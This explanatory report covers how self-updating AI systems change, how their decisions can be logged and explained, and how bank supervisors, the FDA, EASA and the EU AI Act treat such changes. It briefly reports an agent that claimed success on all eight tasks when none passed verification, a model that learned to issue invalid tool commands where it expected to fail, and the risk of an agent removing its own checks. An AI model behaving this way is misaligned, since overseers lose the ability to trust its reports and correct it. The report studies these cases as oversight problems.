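# Explaining and logging the decisions of AI systems that update themselves, and what regulators and auditors require

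## What does it mean for an AI system to update its own behaviour?

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers produced by training on data. For most of the field's history, training ended before release, and a bank or hospital used the same model unchanged until somebody replaced it. Many newer systems keep changing after release. They may retrain on fresh data at set times, store notes on earlier cases and consult them later, or rewrite their own instructions and tools. A self-updating system is one whose behaviour changes as a result of its own operation or of automatic retraining after release.

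Updating makes it harder to answer questions about past decisions. A lender's system might retrain every night on the latest repayment data and keep notes on past cases, which it looks up when a similar application arrives. If it refuses an applicant on 3 March and she asks why on 20 May, it will have retrained 78 times in between and its notes will have changed too. The version that refused her will no longer exist in working form unless the lender saved it.

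### The parts that can change

System state means everything that determines a system's output at a given moment. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, divide it into four parts. Their subject is agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) carries out tasks over many steps with the help of tools, but the division suits the lender as well. They write the state at step *t* as

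θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

where M stands for the model's parameters (its weights), C for instructions and memory, T for tools and W for the workflow, the code that settles which component runs when. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, use nearly the same four. Data that the system retrieves for a case, such as a credit file, fits most naturally under C.

Researchers have built systems that update each of these parts. Self-rewarding language models change their weights by training on pairs of answers that they wrote and scored themselves. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes Dynamic Cheatsheet, which changes its memory by answering each query with notes built from earlier queries and then updating the notes. Voyager changes its tools by writing small programs as it works and adding them to a library for later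 tasks. Gödel Agent changes its workflow by rewriting the code of its own decision procedure. At the lender, the nightly retraining changes M and every new note changes C. A new way of querying the credit bureau would change T, and a new rule for sending borderline cases to an employee would change W.

Lin and colleagues write an update as θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ), where θ is the system's state, τ is the record of what the system did and observed during the step, and r is the feedback it received, such as a score or a written criticism. The old state alone is therefore not enough to work out the new one. Recovering a past state requires having saved either that state or everything that went into the updates leading up to it. The update rule f can also sit partly inside θ, in which case the system may change how it updates itself.

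The parts also change at different speeds. If the lender's system updates its weights each night but adds a note to its memory after each case, it can process two identical applications on the same morning with the same weights but different memory. A label such as "the 3 March version" then identifies the weights but not what was in memory when the system made a given decision.

How much of this counts as self-updating depends partly on the definition's purpose. Lin and colleagues require that some signal of success guides the changes, that the changes persist across sessions, and that the agent makes them without a person approving each step. Those conditions exclude a system that only appends every interaction to a store. This is reasonable for a study of attacks on autonomous agents, but too narrow for the applicant, since an appended note can change the outcome of her case as easily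 as a curated one. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test, which counts a stored record only when the system later reuses it and allows for human approval along the way.

Zhou and colleagues also rank the targets of change by depth, from memory and tools (shallowest) through workflow to weights (deepest). A deeper change can influence more decisions and is harder to attribute or reverse. An employee can open a misleading note in the system's memory and delete it. If the same lesson has gone into the weights, the lender can reload an older copy, provided it kept one, but it has no comparably simple way to remove only that lesson.

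### Different behaviour from the same weights

Three of the four parts can change while the weights stay fixed. In the spring of 2026, for example, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, making the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April the company limited most final answers to 100 words by adding a line to the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's message. When engineers later tested the effect of prompt lines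 by removing them one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic had undone or repaired all three changes by 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the underlying weights were never affected. All three changes involved Opus 4.6, so a customer who recorded only the model name would have had the same entry for the whole period.

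Such changes can happen without the company intending them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, attributed two of them to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

### How updates arrive

Some systems learn continuously from use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its model Composer on users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from live sessions, converts users' responses into reward signals, uses these to adjust all the model's weights, runs automated tests for regressions and deploys the result. A cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, a system could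 go through more than 370 versions between the applicant's refusal and her question.

The same account describes a behaviour that nobody chose. Cursor's engineers had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. Training therefore never penalised invalid commands, and Composer learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers corrected this by counting invalid commands as negative examples. A later investigator could not discover this episode from a list of version numbers, and would need to know what the reward had been and why it changed.

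Scheduled retraining, the lender's method, runs at set times on accumulated data. Its close relative is retraining set off by an event: Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, name a drop in performance, a known change in the inputs and the arrival of much new data as typical triggers for medical devices. Retraining in distinct steps gives an auditor clear points at which to compare old and new. The comparison can still mislead, because developers often renew the test data along with the model. In a constructed example from Burgon and colleagues, measured performance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in two scenarios. In one the model has improved. In the other it has learned nothing, and the new test set is simply easier. To tell the two apart they compute

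learning = S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V)

which is the new model's score on the new data minus the old model's score on that same new data. A lender that writes down only "accuracy rose last night" has not recorded enough to know which of the two happened.

The third route is an update by a supplier. Many firms use a model that runs on a supplier's computers, and send it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The supplier can replace what runs behind the API. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a hosted model can change without a new version number or address, whereas a firm explicitly adopts each new version of an ordinary software library. Although the supplier makes the update, not the system itself, the state of the deployer's system still changes, possibly without the deployer knowing.

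Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine model developers. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names for their models, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version a general name currently points to. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 for several successive versions of its model. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests is the one described in the safety documents. Even a dated name does not guarantee a fixed configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) addresses cases where the configuration changes under a single dated name while the supplier regards the model as the same throughout.

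To measure how often hosted models change, Chauvin and colleagues sent the one-letter prompt "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model). They compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the first word fragment of its reply, and found 37 likely changes across 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or an edited prompt, and it works only where the provider discloses those probabilities.

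### Locked and adaptive systems

Medical device regulators have older terms for these ideas. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a locked model in its digital health glossary as one whose parameters and configuration cannot be updated, so it does not change with use and always gives the same output for the same input. An adaptive model, which the glossary also calls a continual machine learning model, has a defined learning process for changing its behaviour. FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, splits adaptation into two stages. The algorithm first learns how to change, and the update occurs when the new version goes into use. After the update, the same input may produce a different output.

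Burgon and colleagues at the FDA reserve "adaptive" for models that change in versioned steps, and distinguish them from continually learning models, which update with each sample or task. By this definition, the lender's nightly model is adaptive. Composer more or less fits the definition too, because although it learns constantly from use, it reaches users as separate versions.

The term "locked" fits language models badly. The glossary's definition covers configuration, so a system with frozen weights and an editable prompt is not locked. The requirement for identical outputs is even harder to meet. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the same one-letter prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, and the output probabilities fluctuated around a steady average. Other traffic on the same machines and differences in hardware can cause such fluctuations without any update. Locking also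 doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a fixed model can perform worse as the population it serves changes.

### Records and explanations

A decision trace records what is needed to account for a single decision, including the system state that produced it. A change record documents what changed in one update, why, on what evidence and by whose authority. An audit trail combines both kinds of record in time order so that an outsider can follow them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that the trail should be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later alterations, and that it should include approvals and waivers alongside the technical events.

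They illustrate the need with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank must establish which model version, prompt templates and generation settings were in use, who approved the deployment and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many real deployments, they write, that information is scattered across configuration files, engineering logs and email threads. The bank in their example has a committee that approves its model. When a model retrains on a schedule, there may be no approval for the individual update, so the change record has to identify who authorised the schedule and set its limits.

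Even a perfect audit trail does not explain a system's decisions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the output means to the person concerned. The FDA's glossary borrows NIST's definition of explainability but assigns the "why" question to it. Under either scheme, the lender's log does not explain the applicant's score. An employee might learn from it that she scored 0.41 against a cut-off of 0.50, but not whether her short employment history, an old missed payment or a note about some other borrower brought the score down.

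An explanation without a log has the opposite weakness. The lender could feed the March application into the May system and explain whatever comes out. That might be a clear and accurate account of a decision nobody made in March, and the May system might even approve her. What she has asked for is an as-of-decision explanation, one that refers to the state that refused her. To give it, the lender would need:

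- her application as the system received it on 3 March, with any credit file it fetched, since the bureau may have corrected the file since;
- the weights in use that day;
- the notes the system looked up for her case, in the wording they had at that moment;
- the instructions, tools and workflow settings then in force, including the cut-off score, and the exact version of any model that a supplier hosts;
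- the output itself, and whether an employee reviewed or could have overruled it;
- the change records that account for the March state, and those for the 78 retrainings since, if she also wants to know whether she would fare differently now.

The lender would also need a method for deriving reasons from these materials, and the method has to work on the saved March state.

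## Why do governance tools built for unchanging software fall short?

A lender that runs ordinary software already keeps governance records, and it may expect them to cover a self-updating system too. A version number identifies a release. A change ticket is a form on which an employee proposes one change and a manager approves it. A validation report describes how reviewers tested a model, usually before its first use, and what they found. A model card, which a developer publishes with a model, briefly describes the model's intended use, training data, test results and known limits.

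These records suit software that stays the same until a person changes it. Anyone who relies on them assumes that software with the same version number always behaves the same way, that every change has an author and a date, that past test results still hold, and that engineers can reproduce a fault by running the same version on the same input.

### How updating breaks the assumptions

A version number usually refers to code or weights, but instructions and memory can matter as much. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, calls prompts and context "the unlogged variable". It cites FormatSpread, a study in which trivial changes to prompt formatting moved scores by up to 76 points. Of the 24 working systems it examined, 83% had released their code and 71% their prompts, but outsiders could rarely check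 how a system had assembled the rest of its context or how its prompts had changed over time. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor responding to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, argues that when systems plan, use tools and retain state, governance should cover the whole decision-making system, including prompts. A vendor has an interest in a wide definition, but the spring 2026 problems with Claude Code support the argument, because the model's name stayed the same through three changes that users noticed.

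Change tickets are designed for changes that somebody decided to make. At the lender, an employee approved a retraining schedule once, and the system has produced a new model every night since. No employee wrote the notes in the system's memory either. Even when engineers do file a ticket, it may describe something different from the resulting behaviour. A ticket for Cursor's decision to discard examples with invalid commands would have recorded routine data cleaning, but not the bad habit that Composer later learned from it. Tracing such a habit to its cause requires knowing the reward, and Ding and colleagues observe that developers who release a research agent typically do not include a runnable specification of its reward.

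The lender could have the system write the missing records of its own changes, but those records might be wrong. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment called EviBound in which a research agent, controlled only by its prompt, reported success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. The agent's reports matched the verification results only after the experimenters built checks into the system's architecture. The lender would therefore still need evidence that the system's change records are accurate.

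Past test results lose their value for a simpler reason, which is that they belong to a model no longer in use. Testing every new version helps, though less than one might expect. Suppose each nightly retraining has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the automatic tests miss, independently of the other nights. Over the 78 retrainings between the applicant's refusal and her question, the chance of at least one such fault is

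1 − 0.99⁷⁸ ≈ 0.54

or slightly better than even. A gradual decline can also get past the tests. If the lender accepts any version that scores no more than 0.1 percentage points below the previous night's, accuracy could fall by 7.8 points over the same period without a single failed test. Comparing each version with a fixed reference model as well would expose the decline, as long as the test data remained suitable.

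Engineers usually confirm a complaint about software by reproducing the fault. If they run the same version on the same input and see nothing wrong, the complaint looks less credible. That inference fails for a self-updating system, because they may be testing a later state in which the fault has disappeared, or an earlier one in which it had not yet arisen. Only 38% of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and mostly from computing research, so the figure may not apply to lenders or hospitals.

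Model cards have all of these problems too, because a card describes a model at one moment. They also depend on what a supplier is willing to disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they publish about their models. Ding and colleagues cite it as evidence that average transparency has fallen and that training data and computing power are among the most opaque subjects. A lender that builds on such a model cannot fill those gaps in its own documentation.

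### Where the old tools still work

Scheduled retraining fits the older methods fairly well if the developer freezes each version. The nightly job produces a candidate model, and the lender gives it a unique identifier, saves it, tests it and either puts it into service or keeps the previous one. The weights then stay fixed until the next night. An engineer can reload the 3 March model and test it, and the lender can return to the old model if the new one causes problems. The nightly job can record most of the change automatically, including the training data and test results.

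The same discipline must also apply to the other parts of the system, including the notes it adds during the day. The lender could hold new notes in a queue and release them with the nightly model, so that one identifier covers both. The system would then not learn from a morning's cases until the next day. That delay seems minor in lending but would matter more in fraud detection, where an attacker may use the same trick many times in an afternoon.

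Automated systems can keep good records. Ding and colleagues point to the "Robot Scientist" programme of the 2000s, whose machines ran biology experiments and logged their hypotheses, and the origins of those hypotheses, in machine-readable form. They make a similar point about early systems for automated model selection, which searched a limited set of options and had an objective measure of success. These systems all had a bounded range of possible changes and a check that did not depend on the system's own assessment. Medical device and EU approval rules also try to set limits on some changes in advance.

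### What US bank supervisors asked for in 2011

Banks have had to apply these tools to statistical models for years. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the potential for losses and bad decisions from relying on models. The guidance is generally known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

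According to Management Solutions, a consultancy, SR 11-7 covered the development, implementation, use, validation and governance of models, and its broad definition of "model" did not expressly exclude spreadsheets or fixed rules. Protiviti (2026), another consultancy, lists the three core elements of validation under SR 11-7 as conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. To check conceptual soundness, the lender would ask whether the model's design and data were suitable for predicting repayment. Ongoing monitoring would track whether the model still performed as expected, and outcomes analysis would compare its predictions with what borrowers later did.

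Supervisors also expected an annual review. If a model retrains every night, a reviewer who tested only the current version would learn little about the other 364 versions from that year. The review could still be useful if it examined the retraining process and its record over the year.

### What replaced it in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter, more flexible text (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the other documents withdrawn, including the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and a handbook booklet on model risk. The agencies expect the new text to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that it sets no enforceable standards and that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can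 still act where poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the three elements of validation. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need requires a bank to use the model sooner, the agencies recommend that it inform the relevant people of the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance sets no fixed interval for validation after that. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that banks are no longer expected to conduct annual reviews, though they may choose to keep them for their most material models.

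The guidance has no passage on models that retrain themselves. Its most relevant passage lists factors that affect when and how often a bank validates a model, including the "frequency and scope of model changes" and "practical constraints". A supervisor could cite the first to argue that a model that changes every night needs frequent validation, but the bank could cite the second to answer that no team of reviewers can validate a new model every night. The guidance does not settle this disagreement.

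Its account of monitoring does not fit such models well. The agencies ask whether a model performs as expected given possible changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, the relevance of data or market conditions, all of which are outside the model. If performance falls short, the bank considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. This assumes that the bank notices a change in conditions before the model is changed, but the model in the lender's system may already have changed by then.

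Outcomes analysis also comes too late to correct the model it evaluates. Borrowers who default often take months to do so, and by the time repayment data show how well the 3 March model assessed applicants, the lender will have replaced it many times. The lender can still use the results to learn whether its retraining process tends to produce good models and, if it knows which version made each decision, to correct the decisions themselves.

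That knowledge depends on records, but the agencies wrote little about them. They say an effective inventory has enough information to understand the risks of a bank's models, and that documentation can support continuity and the tracking of recommendations, responses and exceptions. They do not ask banks to keep old versions of a model or to link individual decisions to them. A bank could follow the guidance closely and still be unable to tell which version of its model was used to refuse a particular applicant.

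"Effective challenge" applies better to self-updating systems. The agencies use the term for critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing to bring about changes. Experts cannot examine every nightly version, but they can examine the rules for how the system changes: what data it may learn from, which tests it must pass, how far it may move from a reference model and who can stop it. The new flexibility lets a bank spend its effort on those rules instead of on a yearly report, but it also leaves no fixed minimum for a bank that chooses to do little.

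The agencies treat vendor models similarly. They acknowledge that a bank may not get a supplier's code, data or method, but recommend that it validate the product anyway and monitor its results. They say nothing specific about suppliers that replace a model without notice. *Bank AI Audits*, a December 2026 trade article from Regulatory Council, concludes that an approval that predates a vendor's update is not evidence of current oversight.

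### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

A footnote to the new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies say they excluded such models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". In a speech that the Federal Reserve (2026) published on 1 May, its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said supervisors had gradually extended the 2011 guidance beyond its original purpose. She expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI.

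The agencies apply the guidance's principles to statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, whether or not the system updates itself. A conventional credit-scoring model that retrains every night is therefore covered, while a language model with frozen weights and fixed instructions is excluded. If the lender's system uses a conventional model to compute the score and a language model to read notes on earlier cases, a single refusal may depend on both a covered component and an excluded one.

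Some commentators took the exclusion as a sign that supervisors were stepping back. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, argues that the technology was moving too fast for any fixed framework. The footnote gives some support to that view, since the agencies add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for whatever the guidance does not cover. Regulatory Council warns that a bank may label a tool "out of scope" for model risk and no other department will take responsibility for it. Consumer-credit law still applies to a loan refusal, whether or not the guidance covers the tool.

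In April the agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Quartz (2026) still described it as planned in June, and it does not appear to have come out by early December. In November the agencies extended the comment period for a separate consultation on banks' dealings with suppliers, as announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), a software vendor's article from August, reports that examiners were already asking banks of every size how they govern the AI systems that the guidance leaves out.

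On 4 November the OCC, acting on its own, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners named after the current US administration's term for AI. In a footnote, the OCC explains that the April principles cover non-generative, non-agentic systems and that the new framework is more applicable to generative or agentic ones. Examiners are to consider mainly what could go wrong and how much authority the system has, not how sophisticated it is. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

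The framework comes closer than the April guidance to addressing self-updating systems. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model-risk work to a system's rate of change, its tendency to give different outputs for the same input (non-determinism), and its reliance on continuously updated models. The bank may also take the rate of change into account when setting monitoring thresholds, and may watch for rare events that could cause serious harm as well as track average performance.

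Like the April text, the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Much of it also depends on recognising a "material change", after which a bank may document the system's purpose and assess its risks again. That works for a new model or a new use, but less well for a system whose behaviour shifts through thousands of small additions to memory, none of which would seem material. The lender could decide in advance how much accumulated change triggers a new assessment, but it would have to choose the measure and the threshold itself.

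### Audit debt

Stored experience creates a further difficulty, which Ding and colleagues call audit debt. A system saves a lesson from one task, perhaps after a check, and reuses it in later tasks. Each reuse relies on the original check, although conditions may have changed since then. The debt grows as the system makes more decisions based on checks nobody has repeated.

Suppose the lender's system notes in January that seasonal workers at a local resort repay reliably. An employee checks the note against two winters of repayments and approves it. In April the resort announces that it will close. The system keeps retrieving the note whenever a resort worker applies, and by June it has used it in 200 decisions. The audit trail would show that the note and its approval were genuine and that nobody had tampered with them, but not that the approval had stopped being a good reason to trust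 the note.

Ding and colleagues compare four designs that each deal with part of this problem:

- CoPS selects past experiences that resemble the current task, using a cautious statistical criterion. This limits which lessons the system may reuse but does not establish that they are correct.
- A-MEM links notes to one another, so a reviewer can trace how the system assembled a claim. Bad notes can still enter the store.
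- Agent Workflow Memory keeps routines as readable procedures. A person can inspect them, but the system does not automatically test whether they work beyond the tasks that produced them.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, keeps a modification only if it passes a benchmark. It runs that test once, when it adopts the change, and does not repeat it against later tasks.

They found no memory store that combined all of these protections, and none that could distinguish a validated lesson from one that worked by luck. They propose a record of where each reused item came from and a procedure for rechecking it when conditions change.

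The lender cannot use this argument to measure its own debt, because the argument rests on how these systems work rather than on a count of bad decisions. Every model relies on old evidence, and ordinary monitoring is meant to reveal when that evidence has gone stale, but it may be too coarse to catch a single outdated note. If the resort note affects one applicant in 200 and raises the error rate among them from 10% to 40%, the lender's overall error rate rises by only 0.15 percentage points, which an employee could easily mistake for normal variation. Rechecking every note before every use would catch the problem but might cost more than the memory saves. A workable compromise would be to give each note an expiry date, and to recheck sooner those that influence many decisions or concern circumstances known to have changed.

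The risk is greater when a system can modify its own procedures. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent able to edit the logic it uses to select experiences could, in principle, remove the checks that made its earlier changes verifiable. The lender can guard against this by keeping the tests, the expiry rules and the power to approve changes in software that the system has no permission to alter.

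## How much may an approved system change before it needs new approval?

When a regulator approves a self-updating system, it must also decide which later versions the approval covers. A lender that retrains nightly would need 365 reviews a year if every version had to be reviewed. But if later versions never needed review, the approval would provide little evidence about the system in use.

Regulators have taken three main approaches. Europe's aviation regulator proposes to forbid learning while a system is in service. The US FDA lets medical device makers seek approval in advance for a defined set of changes. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after certain unplanned changes, but not after changes the developer planned and assessed at the start.

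### Aviation: no learning in service

The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, dated March 2024, covers offline learning, in which the model is "frozen" at the time of approval. It does not cover online learning, in which a model keeps learning during operation, but it does not ban it either. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance.

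On 10 November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers would train new models offline and introduce them through controlled, documented changes. Systems would be monitored in service for deviations in performance.

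These specifications are still a proposal, and EASA plans a second proposal to connect them to existing aviation rules. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) reports that the proposed third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June, adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and advanced automation in which the human user may be absent. Neither addition implies that EASA will allow learning in flight, because a developer can complete reinforcement learning before approval and then freeze the model.

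A ban helps investigators because they know, after an incident, that the model on the aircraft had not changed since the last documented update. But a frozen model cannot adapt when conditions change, and a correction has to wait for the next update. The ban also does not settle which offline updates need new approval. An airline supplier that retrains a model every month still needs a rule for when the new version differs enough from the old one to go back to the authority.

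### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

In the US, medical device manufacturers can have some future changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the device, and FDA reviews the two together. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without another submission. Congress created this mechanism in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. FDA published draft guidance on such plans for AI in April 2023 and a first final version in December 2024. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version.

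A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) gives examples such as improvements in measured performance, compatibility with more kinds of input, and better results for a defined group of patients. The manufacturer must specify how often updates may occur, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether they apply to every device or only to one site or patient. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), an analysis of the December 2024 version of the guidance, FDA recommends a limited number of modifications, each specific enough to test.

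The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers four subjects:

- data management, including test data that are independent of the training data and come from several sites;
- retraining, including which parts of the model may change and what triggers a new round;
- performance evaluation, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance and checks that nothing else about the device has got worse;
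- update procedures, including how users will learn of the change, how the manufacturer will monitor it and when it will go back to the earlier version.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of unintended bias. It compares the unmodified device with versions that each contain only one of the changes, explains how the changes affect one another, and assesses their cumulative effect.

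In general, changes must stay within the device's intended use. Brown and Szewczyk summarise the guidance's worked examples, which make the limits clearer. A manufacturer could use its plan to retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, but not to add a new kind of prediction. The maker of a tool for examining skin lesions could extend it to more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but would need a new submission to add thermal imaging or to offer the tool directly to patients.

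Automatic updates have to meet the same conditions as manual ones. A device that learned after every patient would have to pass the protocol's tests before each new version took effect, and its manufacturer would have to describe in advance what the learning could change. This seems feasible for a monitor that adjusts one alarm threshold within fixed limits, but it would be much harder for a system that adjusts all of its weights or writes notes to itself in ordinary language.

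Baumhardt reports that if an update fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the update. The manufacturer may retest if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. An update that passes needs no submission, but the manufacturer documents it in its quality management system. Brown and Szewczyk report that the labelling should describe the change, the evidence supporting it and the inputs or outputs it affects. A new version of the model also needs a new unique device identifier, the code that distinguishes one device version from another.

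The guidance is non-binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan without new authorisation may be selling an "adulterated" or "misbranded" device, which can lead to enforcement. Most changes to the plan also need new authorisation.

FDA's comparison rules limit one kind of gradual drift. Many devices reach the US market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the predicate as it was before any changes under that plan. A later version can serve as a predicate only after FDA has cleared that version itself. Otherwise, each manufacturer could use a competitor's latest update as the baseline, and devices could drift far from anything FDA had reviewed.

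It is less clear how often FDA has authorised such plans. FDA's page on the guidance gives no total, and neither do Baumhardt or Brown and Szewczyk. Somebody could count the plans device by device, because FDA's authorisation letters identify each one by title and version and its public summaries describe them. A detailed procedure is not evidence that manufacturers use it widely or for frequent retraining.

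### The EU AI Act: reassessment after an unplanned change

The AI Act also lets developers plan changes in advance, but it starts by defining which changes invalidate the original assessment. These rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and will apply from late 2027 at the earliest. Before marketing such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

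CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, explains which changes count as substantial modifications under Article 3(23). A change made after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. An unplanned bug fix that affects neither compliance nor purpose is not substantial. A planned change is not substantial either, but the system must still meet the requirements afterwards.

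Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 clarifies that these changes must also have been assessed at that point, so it is not enough for the provider to have predicted that the system would learn.

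The recital calls for reassessment if an unplanned change "may affect" compliance, whereas Article 3(23) applies when compliance is affected. The difference matters for systems that are retrained often, because almost any retraining might change the error rates for different groups of applicants, but only testing can show whether it has. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles, so a provider has some basis for testing first and reassessing only if it finds a problem.

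Article 15(4) adds a duty that applies even to planned learning. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs to later operations. Such a feedback loop can arise in lending, because a lender observes repayments only from people it accepted. If its model wrongly refuses most seasonal workers, the next model will be trained on few examples of seasonal workers repaying.

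A provider of a lending system could use the exemption by stating at the outset that the model will retrain nightly on the same kinds of data, that its accuracy on a fixed test must stay above 80%, and that error rates for different age groups must stay within three percentage points of one another. A new version would probably count as a predetermined change if it stayed within those limits but not otherwise, and the provider could program the system to reject any version that fell outside them. However, the provisions do not set these limits, and an assessor could reasonably find the provider's choices too loose.

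The European Commission plans to clarify the boundary in guidelines on substantial modification. These are on its list of planned documents, reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft guidance the Commission issued in May 2026 deals only with whether a system is high-risk. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming.

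Until they appear, the closest model is the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules. As CERRE summarises it, a change is substantial if it requires extra safeguards because it goes beyond what the manufacturer first assessed, introduces a new danger or increases an existing one. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. When a changed product is reassessed, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

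### Four changes to a hiring system

CERRE applies these rules to a hypothetical retailer that buys a system its vendor had assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human resources department then uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it their attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings from candidates. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor did not anticipate them, because they alter the system's purpose, data and functions.

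The retailer would then become the provider under Article 25(1)(b), which covers third parties that substantially modify a high-risk system. It would have to arrange a conformity assessment for software it did not build. The vendor must help with information and technical access, but CERRE finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification, so the vendor might not know its help was needed.

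CERRE also describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open. The provisions point to a different question in each case:

- The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies. If the vendor had the system assessed for ranking job applicants in general, the purpose is the same. If the assessment covered only entry-level shop work, ranking candidates for senior management is arguably a new purpose, even though both uses fall under employment in the Act's list of high-risk areas.
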